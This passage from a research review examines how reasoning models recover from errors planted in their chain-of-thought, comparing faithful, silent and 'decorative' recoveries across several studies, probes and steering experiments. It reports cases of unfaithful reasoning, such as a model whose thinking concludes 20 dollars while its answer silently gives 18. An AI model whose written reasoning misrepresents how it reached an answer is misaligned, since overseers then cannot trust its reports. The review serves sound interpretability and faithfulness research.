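If recovery depends on reading the error, models should recover more often from errors that are easier to notice. Yee and colleagues tested this in 2024, in three experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They drew 300 correct traces per model from each of four sets of word problems, inserted errors into them, and had three trained students sort the recoveries by hand.

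The students sorted recoveries into five categories. Yee and colleagues classed a recovery as unfaithful if the text gave no sign of how the model got back to the right value, or if it contained something unintelligible on the way. They classed it as faithful if the model named the error, redid the calculation, or wrote the right value directly after the wrong one. Only naming the error is clearly an open recovery, so the rate of faithful recoveries is an upper limit on how often models did that.

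In the first experiment, the researchers raised a number by 1 or 101. In the pens problem, this would turn 24 pens into 25 or 125. The table shows the results for GSM8K, the grade-school problems, as percentages of all responses.

| Model and error | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plus 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4, plus 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus, plus 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
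| Claude 3 Opus, plus 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B, plus 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B, plus 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. The size of the error would have made no difference if the models had ignored the altered number, so all three must have taken it into account, including Claude 3 Opus, which hardly ever acknowledged an error. It is less clear how they then recovered. They may have corrected the 125, or treated it as a sign that the trace was unreliable and worked out the answer from the question.

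The second experiment gave models a reason to expect errors. In one version, the researchers replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters in the text before the error with random ones. This raised recovery in all three models. The largest increase was in Claude 3 Opus, which went from 70% to 99% on GSM8K, though nearly all of its recoveries were unfaithful.

A typo in one word isn't evidence that a sum elsewhere is wrong. Claude may have become better at spotting wrong numbers, as Pereira's students did once they knew their file could be wrong, or it may have relied less on the whole trace. Yee and colleagues put an error in every trace, so their results can't show whether the typos would also have led models to reject correct numbers.

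In the other version, the prompt told the model to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes. Faithful recoveries became more common in all three models, rising from 3% to 16% for Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K. Total recoveries rose only slightly in GPT-4 and Claude, and not detectably in Llama. The instruction seems to have affected whether models showed a correction more than whether they reached the right answer.

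The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much evidence the text contained for the right value. A copying error changes a number repeated from earlier in the text, such as writing "7 boxes" when the question says 4. A calculation error changes a new result, such as 24 to 26. A propagated error changes both a new result and its next appearance, so the model continues from "4 × 6 = 26, and 26 − 5". On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of copying errors, 79% of calculation errors and 26% of propagated errors.

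The last figure is good evidence that GPT-4 used what it had written. The question and the model's ability to solve it were the same in all three conditions, but when the wrong value appeared twice, the model usually failed to recover the right answer. This may also help explain the low scores that Silver and colleagues found, since some of their edits changed both a number and the result that followed from it.

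### Whether two mechanisms are at work

Yee and colleagues interpreted these results using the logic of dissociation, which comes from psychology and neuroscience. If a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, the two abilities probably don't rely on exactly the same mechanism. Similarly, if a change to the trace affects faithful and unfaithful recoveries differently, the model may have two ways of recovering.

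Larger errors affected the models differently. GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones. In Claude 3 Opus, faithful recoveries fell slightly and unfaithful ones rose sharply. In Llama 3, both kinds rose, though unfaithful recoveries rose much more. The rise in both kinds doesn't fit Yee and colleagues' statement that whatever increased one kind decreased the other.

A single mechanism could also produce some of these patterns. If a model has one process for detecting errors and comments only when the signal is strong, a larger error would turn some unfaithful recoveries into faithful ones, as apparently happened in GPT-4. The two rates also can't vary independently, because they add up to at most 100%. Since GPT-4 recovered faithfully from 81% of the large errors, it could have recovered unfaithfully from at most 19%.

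The third experiment is harder to explain with a single process. On two of the four sets of problems, repeating the error cut GPT-4's faithful recoveries from 51% to 16% and from 55% to 14%, while unfaithful recoveries rose from 23% to 36% and from 21% to 41%. A weaker signal could make the model comment on the error less often, but total recoveries fell too. Some unfaithful recoveries probably did not depend on checking the altered number. The case that the model reads and checks the trace is therefore stronger for faithful recoveries than for recoveries in general.

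### Interrupting reasoning models

Those three models date from before reasoning models became common. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each model's own trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and let the model continue eight times. They called a model majority-robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The tests covered 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, and produced 2.9 million continuations.

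The table lists the changes and how much they lengthened or shortened the reasoning of two of the models, not counting the inserted text.

| Change to the trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step by another model | 0% | +8% |
| Same reasoning in different words | −60% | −44% |
| Random characters in the last step | +34% | +6% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +124% | +167% |
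| Wrong next step | +9% | +16% |
| Invented mathematical fact | +15% | +18% |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | +21% | +35% |

Most models recovered from nearly all the wrong steps. QwQ-32B answered 99% of the logic problems correctly even after five wrong steps, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between each one and the next. The smallest model's accuracy was 63% after one wrong step and 46% after five.

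In one problem from the transcripts, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model objected at once and went back to the condition in the problem. When they instead inserted a correct step from another model, the original model also began with "Wait", but it tried the step on the number 23 and accepted it. This is stronger evidence of checking than an objection alone, because the model questioned both insertions and judged each correctly.

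### Expressions of doubt

To see whether such reactions were common, von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences seemed to express doubt about the earlier reasoning. The share jumped immediately after most changes, especially irrelevant and misleading ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer. When the researchers checked the classifier, it wrongly flagged 12% of sentences that expressed no doubt, so much of the 15.3% may be false alarms, but these alone would not easily explain a jump right after a change.

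Rewording the trace instead lowered the share of doubtful sentences to 7.6%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. The rewording seems to have removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. Most models' reasoning also became much shorter. The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover and that removing it from the trace makes them check less.

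That explanation is plausible, but the rewording changed more than the amount of doubt. It replaced the whole trace up to that point, while the other changes affected only the last step. GPT-5.1 also classified 7% of a sample of reworded mathematics traces as not equivalent to the originals, so some may have lost useful content. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ solved 66% of problems after an error in an opening it had written, but only 24% when another model had written the opening. They suggest that QwQ starts checking itself only when the text resembles its usual style.

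In a more direct test on the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change. This raised majority robustness by 20.5 points when the change was an unrelated topic inserted early on, but by less than one point at every position when the change was a wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. The test shows that an expression of doubt can bring a model back from a digression, but it provides little evidence about whether models need one to catch an error.

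Models don't always write a correction when they recover from an error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into grade-school problems. Models derived from DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but often still gave the right answer. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of the same errors, and from 81.9% of errors in harder mathematics. Whether a model comments on an error evidently depends heavily on its training.

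### What the extra length means

Recovery takes extra text, so the length of the reasoning can show a reaction to an error even without words such as "wait". The best comparison is between a wrong step and a correct one from another model. QwQ's reasoning grew by 16% after the wrong step and by 8% after the correct one. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning grew by 9% after the wrong step and barely changed after the correct one. Both models apparently wrote some of the extra text in response to the error itself, rather than ignoring it.

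The comparison is necessary because some models react strongly to any interruption. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step. In every model, the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened reasoning more than a wrong step did, although it contained no mathematical error. Extra length may therefore reflect surprise or confusion as well as checking, much as people slow down after a rare, irrelevant sound.

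### Problems that every model could solve

The high recovery rates partly reflect the choice of problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so they could attribute later failures to the altered text. But a model that can comfortably solve a problem can also reject that text and start again from the question.

Another of their tests suggests that this happened often. They changed traces at the 30% mark and had a different model continue them. The smallest model was majority-robust on 67% of problems when it continued QwQ's traces, hardly better than the 65% it reached with its own. QwQ reached 97% when it continued the smallest model's traces. The finishing model's ability mattered far more than the quality of the opening.

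However, early changes did more damage than late ones. This suggests that models didn't recover only by starting again from the question, because the position of the change would then have mattered little. A later change leaves more correct steps in place, and models probably used them to recover. When the change came 90% of the way through, some traces may already have contained the final answer, which the model could then copy.

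### Finding errors when asked

Models that check their traces should be able to locate errors in them. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of reasoning traces in which the model has to find the first wrong step. In multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44% of the time, compared with 90% for QwQ-32B and 91% for OpenAI's o3. On bracket matching, the scores were 17%, 67% and 89%.

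Training for reasoning doesn't fully account for the improvement. A version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning scored 76% on the arithmetic, the same as the version with it, although it did far worse at finding errors in word sorting (3% versus 51%). Two larger models derived from DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4 at finding errors in logical deduction.

Saffarini found that error detection can also depend heavily on a trace's format. A model that scores high on one test may therefore still miss errors in its own ordinary reasoning, when nobody has told it to look for them.

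### Training models to check

If models recover by checking their work, getting better at checking should help them recover. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models by rewarding them only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. They trained other copies in the usual way, by rewarding correct solutions.

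They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps of existing solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes. A model trained to judge solutions recovered much more often than the original model, while one trained to produce solutions recovered only slightly more often. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training led to almost the same average accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems (38.4% and 38.9%), so better problem-solving probably doesn't explain the difference in recovery.

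This is stronger evidence than a transcript containing "wait", because the researchers changed the ability thought to matter and recovery improved. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think it had stopped writing "fake" checks, which look like verification but have little effect on the answer. If they are right, a model can write fewer checks and still check more effectively.

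### Doubt without detection

A written doubt can also cause a model to correct itself when it has not detected an error. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters state their confidence after every step. When the models made their own errors, their average confidence that the reasoning was still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

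Theron then changed the stated confidence at the error to 10%. This raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points, depending on the model, compared with a stated confidence of 95%, so the models evidently used the figure. But when Theron attached the same low figure to correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points because models abandoned good reasoning. Low stated confidence can therefore make a model reconsider a step whether or not the step is wrong.

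A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to what its activations encode about errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a trace was wrong, even though the model's stated confidence barely differed between correct and wrong traces.

### Corrections for show

The phrase "wait, let me check" is common in the traces that reasoning models learn from, and a model could repeat it without checking anything. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million traces from models with up to 8 billion parameters. About 6% of the traces contained such a change, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. The researchers see the changes as symptoms of instability rather than insight.

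Models may change course mostly on problems they are already getting wrong, so lower accuracy doesn't show that changing course was a mistake. Similarly, people who see a doctor are less healthy than those who don't. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) supports this reading. Self-correction was only modestly related to accuracy overall, but among traces with at least one detected failure, the recovery rate was 39 points higher when the model corrected itself. This is still a correlation, and the models may have corrected themselves mainly on problems they found easier.

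Researchers can use a model's activations to look for evidence that a change of mind in its text reflects a change inside the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations during reasoning. On easier questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. But the text contained backtracking and sudden realizations almost only in responses where the classifiers' prediction shifted substantially, which counts against the idea that such remarks are mere performance. Boppana and colleagues did not consistently find the remark and the shift at the same step, however, so they could not establish that one caused the other.

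Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual steps, including self-checks. They altered the numbers in a step and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact (N) and once with those steps altered too (S). The step's score is

½(|N| + |S|)

The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. When Kimi-K2.6, a much newer and larger model, worked on competition mathematics problems, about 35% of its steps were decorative. A low score may miss small effects that add up over many steps. But when the researchers altered the steps before a self-check and left the check itself correct, the model sometimes ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

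In those cases, the model was using its trace but not the check. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the activations on the check, which got models to follow it and recover the right answer in up to about 51% of such cases. A model can therefore use a calculation in its trace without using the self-check that follows, so it is risky to judge the whole trace by its most thoughtful-looking sentences.

### Reading a trace without needing it

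When a model explicitly corrects an error in its trace, this is good evidence that it read the step but weaker evidence that it normally relies on that step. A teacher who corrects a pupil's "4 × 6 = 26" has read it carefully but doesn't need the pupil's work to solve the problem. Similarly, a model might notice and correct the 26, then give an answer it could have reached from the question alone.

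The ability to recover also doesn't depend on written steps. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that reasons entirely in its activations. On multiple-choice questions, it tentatively settled on one option and then moved away from it in 32% of cases, usually toward the right answer. If a model that writes out its reasoning can do the same, some of its written corrections may reflect changes it has already made in its activations.

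Llama's answer about the apartment building is harder to dismiss as a teacher's correction, because the model calculated 67.5 from the wrong total before it objected. But it then returned to the question and worked out the right total, 120, with one easy multiplication. It used the written total, though it might not have needed one on a problem this simple.

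## Does silent recovery mean the trace was bypassed?

An open correction at least shows that the model read the wrong step. If the model writes "24 − 5 = 19" after the inserted 26 and never mentions the error, a reader can't tell whether it read the 26. By Jia and Mu's main labels, Gemma 2 9B silently recovered in this way in 94.5% of its continuations on grade-school word problems. They conclude that it bypassed the altered trace, reaching the answer without consulting it. They may be right, but other processes would produce the same text.

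### Four explanations

The model may have bypassed the trace, working out 38 from the question without using anything it had written.

The model may instead have taken the right value from redundant information elsewhere in the trace. The factors 4 and 6 are still written next to the wrong product, 26, so a model that multiplies them again gets 24 without having to notice the error.

A third possibility is hidden repair, in which the model reads the 26, detects the error, and corrects for it without comment. People can also register errors they don't report, as Logan and Crump's typists did when their fingers slowed after mistakes the screen had hidden.

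Finally, the model may have seen the problem during training and memorized the answer.

If the model bypassed the trace or remembered the answer, the altered text had no influence on the result, but a model that relied on redundancy or corrected the error without showing it was using the trace all along.

### Why the outcome alone can't decide

Suppose a model uses its trace with probability u, and corrects an error in a trace it uses with probability c. Suppose also that it always gets the right answer when it doesn't use the trace. An inserted error then reaches the answer only if the model uses the trace and fails to correct it, so the propagation rate is

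p = u(1 − c)

If 30% of errors reach the answer, the model might use only 30% of its traces and never correct anything (u = 0.3, c = 0). It might also use every trace and correct 70% of the errors (u = 1, c = 0.7), or use 60% of traces and correct half of the errors in them (u = 0.6, c = 0.5). Running the test more times would estimate the 30% more precisely but would not separate u from c.

The propagation rate does set a minimum for u, because c can't be less than zero, so here the model must use at least 30% of its traces. Open corrections raise the minimum, since a model has to read an error to name it. If 30% of errors propagate and the model openly corrects another 20%, it used the trace at least half the time.

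Researchers can estimate u and c separately by varying something that should affect correction but not use. Error size is a good candidate, and the three models that Yee and colleagues tested recovered more often from larger errors.

In Gemma, by contrast, the propagation rate varied by no more than 4 percentage points whether Jia and Mu changed numbers by adding 1, doubling them, or doubling them and adding 3. So few errors propagated on the word problems that the rate had little room to vary, but it varied just as little on harder arithmetic, where most errors propagated. Gemma's recoveries apparently didn't depend on detecting an implausible number, which favors bypass or redundancy over hidden repair.

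### Accuracy without a trace

A model can bypass its trace only on problems it can solve without one. If r is the share of runs that end in silent recovery and a is the share of problems the model solves without a trace, bypass can explain silent recovery in at most a of the runs, and at least r − a need another explanation. For example, if a model silently recovers in 70% of runs but solves only 20% of the problems without a trace, at least 50% of the runs need another explanation. If it solves 90% without a trace, bypass could explain every silent recovery.

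Researchers can tighten this limit by choosing problems that models rarely solve without reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) had models answer each problem five times without reasoning, and kept only the problems that the models got wrong at least four times. If an inserted-error test used such problems, models could rarely recover by bypassing the trace or recalling a memorized answer.

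The text that a model writes after the error complicates this calculation. In a test without a trace, the model must answer at once, but in an inserted-error test it can write hundreds of tokens first. Every token gives the network another pass, and the new text may contain a complete solution. A model that can't work out the price of the pens in a single pass may easily do so in three new lines. In that case, a is too low, and the calculation overstates how often the model used the altered text.

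Extra forward passes alone may not help much, since Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots did not improve accuracy, but writing new reasoning steps probably does. A fairer comparison would remove the altered trace and let the model write as much as it normally does after the error. Even this comparison could mislead in the other direction, because a wrong trace may distract a model from a solution it would otherwise have found.

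Whether a fresh solution bypasses the trace also depends on what counts as the trace. A model that ignores the 26 and writes "4 × 6 = 24" has bypassed the altered text, but its answer may depend entirely on the new text. Such a run therefore provides little evidence about whether written reasoning in general affects the answer.

### Wrong thinking followed by a right answer

This matters for the most detailed study of silent recovery, by Phan and colleagues. The reasoning models they tested first think, in text set off by special markers, and then write an answer section for the user, which often includes a short solution. For each problem, the researchers had GPT-5 write the opening lines of the thinking, ending in an arithmetic error. The tested models continued from there, and the researchers checked the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

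In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. After the inserted error "3 + 4 = 6", a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded in its thinking that Janet makes 20 dollars. In the answer section it wrote 3 + 4 = 7, subtracted 7 from 16, and correctly answered 18 dollars. It didn't mention that the two solutions differed.

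On GSM8K-Error, the grade-school problems with inserted errors, three R1 models of different sizes silently recovered in 55% to 77% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. On harder competition mathematics, they silently recovered in 41% to 58%.

Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family, openly corrected far more of its errors. It silently recovered in 20% of cases on the grade-school problems and in either 6% or 11% on the harder ones (the paper gives both figures).

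The limits on u therefore differ widely between the two models. If Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on the grade-school problems followed from the inserted error, it bypassed the altered text in at most about 20% of cases. For the largest R1 model, the share could be anywhere from zero to 74%.

### Do the controls exclude bypass?

Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect and correct errors. They changed the set-up in several ways to test two other explanations, memorization and bypass. The table shows how often the thinking was wrong but the final answer was right on grade-school problems.

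| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| New problems | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question hidden | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Answer starts "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3% | 22% | 31% | 30% |

GPT-5 wrote the new problems by changing the names, numbers and setting of each original while keeping the same steps. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos's oranges, with a different answer. Silent recovery was about as common on the new problems as on the originals in the larger models, and more common on the new problems in the two smaller ones, so memorized answers can't explain most of it. The models may still have learned a method for problems of this kind, but applying that method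 to the numbers in the question would bypass the trace.

Hiding the question is the best test of bypass, because it leaves the model with only the corrupted trace. The R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases, which they must have done by reading the trace. But the trace about Janet includes the 3 eggs, the 4 eggs, the total of 16 and the price, so a model that adds 3 and 4 again will get 7 whether or not it noticed that the earlier sum was wrong. The result is good evidence of redundancy, but the models could have recovered without hidden repair.

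It also shows only that the models can recover from the trace alone. When the question is available, they may use it to recover instead.

Making the answer start with "Based on my thinking above" was supposed to force the model to rely on its thinking. It can't guarantee this, since the model can write those words and then solve the problem directly from the question. Still, silent recovery fell in all four models, and on the harder problems it fell from 58% to 33% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 32% in the largest. We would expect this drop if some of the recoveries had come from ignoring the thinking.

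When the thinking ended right after the error, Qwen3-4B's rate of silent recovery rose from 20% to 81%, so it could evidently solve most of these problems in the answer section. In the original set-up, it had often carried the error through to a wrong conclusion and then repeated that conclusion in its answer. It was therefore using its thinking in many of those runs, even though it could have done without most of it.

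Adding "Wait" lowered the rate of silent recovery on these problems because the models more often corrected the error openly. They could have corrected more errors in the thinking than they did. This makes hidden repair more plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

These controls rule out memorized answers as the main explanation. They also show that bypass can't explain the recoveries that occurred when the question was hidden. But bypass remains possible in the original set-up, where the model could see the question and had room in the answer section to solve the problem again.

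### A signal that accompanies recovery

Phan and colleagues also looked for hidden repair in the models' activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on answer sections that all ended correctly, some after correct thinking and others after wrong thinking. The probe told the two kinds apart almost perfectly.

The probe might have been detecting the incorrect text earlier in the trace rather than the recovery, so the researchers also tested it on runs in which the model had failed to recover. It labeled at least 98.6% of recovered runs as recoveries, but also 64% to 68% of the unrecovered runs in the original set-up. A probe that responded only to recovery would have labeled very few of the unrecovered runs that way, so this one was probably responding to both the incorrect text and the recovery.

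A second probe learned to distinguish recovered from unrecovered runs directly, so both groups contained wrong thinking. On grade-school problems, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case of one kind than to a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

However, the activations came from the answer section, which contains correct arithmetic such as 3 + 4 = 7 when the model recovers and presumably contains the wrong sum when it fails. The probe may therefore have detected the result of the recovery instead of its cause. A probe that predicted recovery from activations before the answer section would be better evidence of a cause.

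The researchers averaged the difference in activations between answer sections that followed wrong thinking and those that followed correct thinking, and called the result the critique vector. "Wait", "however", "nope" and "wrongly" ranked near the top of the words this vector made more likely. They then added the vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing, a technique called steering.

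On GSM8K-Error, Qwen3-4B answered 77% of the problems correctly without steering. Adding the critique vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just above 50%. On the problems used to choose where to apply the vector, the largest R1 model's accuracy ranged from 70% with the vector subtracted to 86% with it added. The critique vector had a consistent effect on how well models found errors, but a vector made from the word "wrong" did not.

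This is the best evidence for hidden repair, because changing something related to noticing errors also changed recovery. But the vector may instead control how much the model relies on its thinking. It comes from comparing answers that contradict the thinking with answers that agree with it, so adding the vector may just make contradiction more likely. A model that relies less on its thinking could then solve the problem directly from the question, bypassing the trace.

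Adding the vector also made Qwen3-4B somewhat more likely to find fault with correct solutions, which greater distrust would also do. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because overall accuracy at finding errors rose by about 2 percentage points in all four models on one benchmark. With the vector subtracted, the largest R1 model still gave the right answer 70% of the time, so either the steering only partly suppressed hidden repair or most of the recoveries had another source.

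### An error signal that doesn't correct errors

In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues studied errors that models made themselves and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Their probe used the activations at the end of a trace to predict whether the answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B. Using only the first step, it scored 0.79, while a classifier that saw the text of that step scored 0.59. In three of the four models compared, wrong traces scored clearly higher than right traces for the same problem, so the probe was not just identifying hard problems.

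The researchers then tried to use this signal to improve the models' answers:

- They subtracted the error direction from the activations while the model was writing. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and in the 3-billion-parameter model it fell by 6 at the strongest setting.
- They generated 12 solutions and picked the one with the lowest error score. The smaller model got 62% of problems right this way, compared with 75% when they took the most common answer.
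- They asked the model to try again, which lowered accuracy by 3 points. When they asked only after real errors, accuracy rose by 1 point.
- They mixed in activations from a correct solution. With equal parts of each, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it.

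Their experiments don't fully support this. Picking among finished solutions and asking for another attempt test whether the signal is useful to a researcher, but not whether it affects the model. Mixing activations from two texts made the output incoherent, and we can't learn what one part of a computation does from an intervention that breaks all of it.

One of their own results suggests the opposite. When they subtracted the error direction on problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved only some of the time, accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. But these percentages fit a set of only 15 problems, so the rise may represent just two more correct answers.

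The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yuan and colleagues' signal distinguishes traces that end in wrong answers from traces that end in right ones. Phan and colleagues built their vector from runs in which the model had already recovered, so it includes whatever accompanies a correction. One change in a model's activations could mark an error without leading to a correction, and a different change could produce the correction. The two papers also studied different errors, and Phan and colleagues found that silent recovery almost disappeared when nobody had inserted an error.

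The papers do conflict if we read Yuan and colleagues as saying that no internal representation of errors can affect reasoning, because steering with the critique vector clearly affected it.

### Detection without repair

Hidden repair requires the model to detect the error and act on that detection. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested both parts in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems in two to four stages and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Some wrong answers were off by 1, while others were ten times too large, had the wrong unit or came from the wrong operation.

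In all five set-ups, a probe could detect from the activations whether the earlier answer was wrong, with an AUROC above 0.98. It also worked well on kinds of error it wasn't trained on. But the same probe was no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

The probe's scores were no higher when the model recovered than when it didn't. This counts against hidden repair in these models, because one would expect higher scores with recovery if stronger detection led to repair. But as Goel and colleagues note, a signal that is strong after almost every error can't show which errors the model will correct. The models also solved less than a third of the problems even when no error was inserted, so the inserted errors probably turned few right answers into wrong ones.

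*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument against hidden repair. It argues that a model's doubt has no effect on later text until the model writes it down, because each new token depends only on the text so far. If so, a model would have to write something like "wait" before it could correct an error.

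But the network computes each token through its activations, so a model that detects that the 26 is wrong during one pass can write 19 at the end of the same pass. Later passes would have to detect the error again from the text. That is a reason to write the doubt down, but nothing prevents later passes from detecting the error again.

Kim and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive than the argument. They took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models, cut them at various points, and inserted a short doubt such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The models reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. When the researchers cut the solutions near the end and added nothing, the models almost never recovered. The models could evidently correct some of these errors, but didn't until the doubt was in the text.

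The experiment can't show how often models repair errors silently, because it included only solutions with wrong answers.

### Redundancy

Redundancy doesn't require the model to detect anything. Researchers study it by testing whether a step is necessary or sufficient for the right answer. A step is necessary if removing it makes the answer wrong, and sufficient if adding it to a failing solution corrects the answer.

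Yu and colleagues define sufficiency for a whole chain of steps, as the probability that supplying the chain would turn a wrong answer into a right one. They then combine this with necessity in a single score for each step. Let S be the original trace and S′ the trace with one step replaced and all the later steps written again. The score is

P(the answer is right with S and wrong with S′)

If the original trace always gives the right answer, this is the probability of a wrong answer with S′. Suppose a researcher replaces "4 × 6 = 24", has the model finish the solution ten times, and gets the right answer seven times. The step scores 0.3, the same 30% as in the calculation with u and c, and with the same ambiguity. A low score may mean that the model bypassed the step, rebuilt it from elsewhere or repaired the replacement.

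Low scores are common on easy problems. Yu and colleagues removed steps that scored below a threshold from Qwen-2.5-72B's solutions to grade-school math problems, which cut the average length from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. This difference can reflect both more redundant steps on easy problems and more bypassing of the trace.

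Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, applied the same measure to reasoning models' traces for ten questions. The average score was 0.41, so replacing a single step usually left the answer right. Pruning the traces raised the score to 0.88. The researchers also found that models mostly repeat their earlier reasoning when they double-check an answer. These checks may correct very little, but they leave a second copy of many intermediate values.

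Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the models could rarely solve without a trace, which helps to separate redundancy from bypass. They removed any sentence that gave away the answer and cut the trace off once it contained enough to reach the answer. They then removed more steps one by one, as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough.

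The models needed some of the trace but could do without most individual steps, so it is risky to infer from an edit to one step that a model bypassed the trace. However, some of the removed steps may have contained nothing useful, while others duplicated information that appeared elsewhere. Only the duplicates are redundant in the relevant sense, because a model could still get their information from the rest of the trace.

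To find duplicates, researchers have to change several steps together. Zhao and colleagues do this in one half of their score, where they test a step after altering the earlier ones. They treat that half as a measure of sufficiency.

Suppose a trace gives the number of pens as 24 in two places. Changing the second 24 may not affect the answer while the first is correct, so the second seems unnecessary. If the first is already wrong, the second may be the model's only source for the right number, and changing it should have a large effect. Changing a step that the model bypasses should have no effect in either case.

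### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Suppose a model silently recovers from "4 × 6 = 26" and answers 38. Three further tests, run separately, would show how it got there. The first changes the question to 5 boxes and leaves the trace alone. The second keeps the original question but replaces the calculation in the trace with "She has 26 pens", which removes the factors from the trace. The third keeps the original question and trace but suppresses the activations that register the error.

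| Explanation | Question says 5 boxes | Factors removed from trace | Error detection suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 50 | 38 | 38 |
| Redundancy | 38 | 42 | 38 |
| Hidden repair | 38 or 50 | 38 or 42 | 42 |
| Memorized answer | 38 | 38 | 38 |

A model that repairs an error could get the right number from either the question or the trace, so the first two edits don't give a single prediction for hidden repair. The third edit does give one, because a model that reads the 26 and can't detect that it is wrong should carry it forward. The model would have to continue from the edited step each time, and the researcher would need many problems, since a model may recover in different ways on different runs.

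Jia and Mu tried to suppress Gemma's error detection, and so turn its silent recoveries into propagated errors, by steering along a direction from one of their probes, but all 726 attempts failed. Bypass would explain this, since a model that never used the altered step would have no repair to suppress. But steering in random directions did no better, so they may have chosen a direction that the model doesn't use.

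Open corrections offer a way to check whether silent recoveries come from hidden repair. If suppressing a signal stops a model from writing "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24" but leaves its accuracy on correct traces unchanged, the signal probably helps the model detect errors. If the same intervention leaves silent recoveries intact, hidden repair is unlikely to explain them.

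## Is an inserted error treated like the model's own?

All of these tests use an error that the model didn't write. A capable model almost never writes "4 × 6 = 26", so the edit puts it in a situation it would rarely reach on its own. It may treat the text as unreliable, stop using the number, or solve the problem again from the start. The test would then measure how the model handles strange text, which may differ from how it uses an unedited trace.

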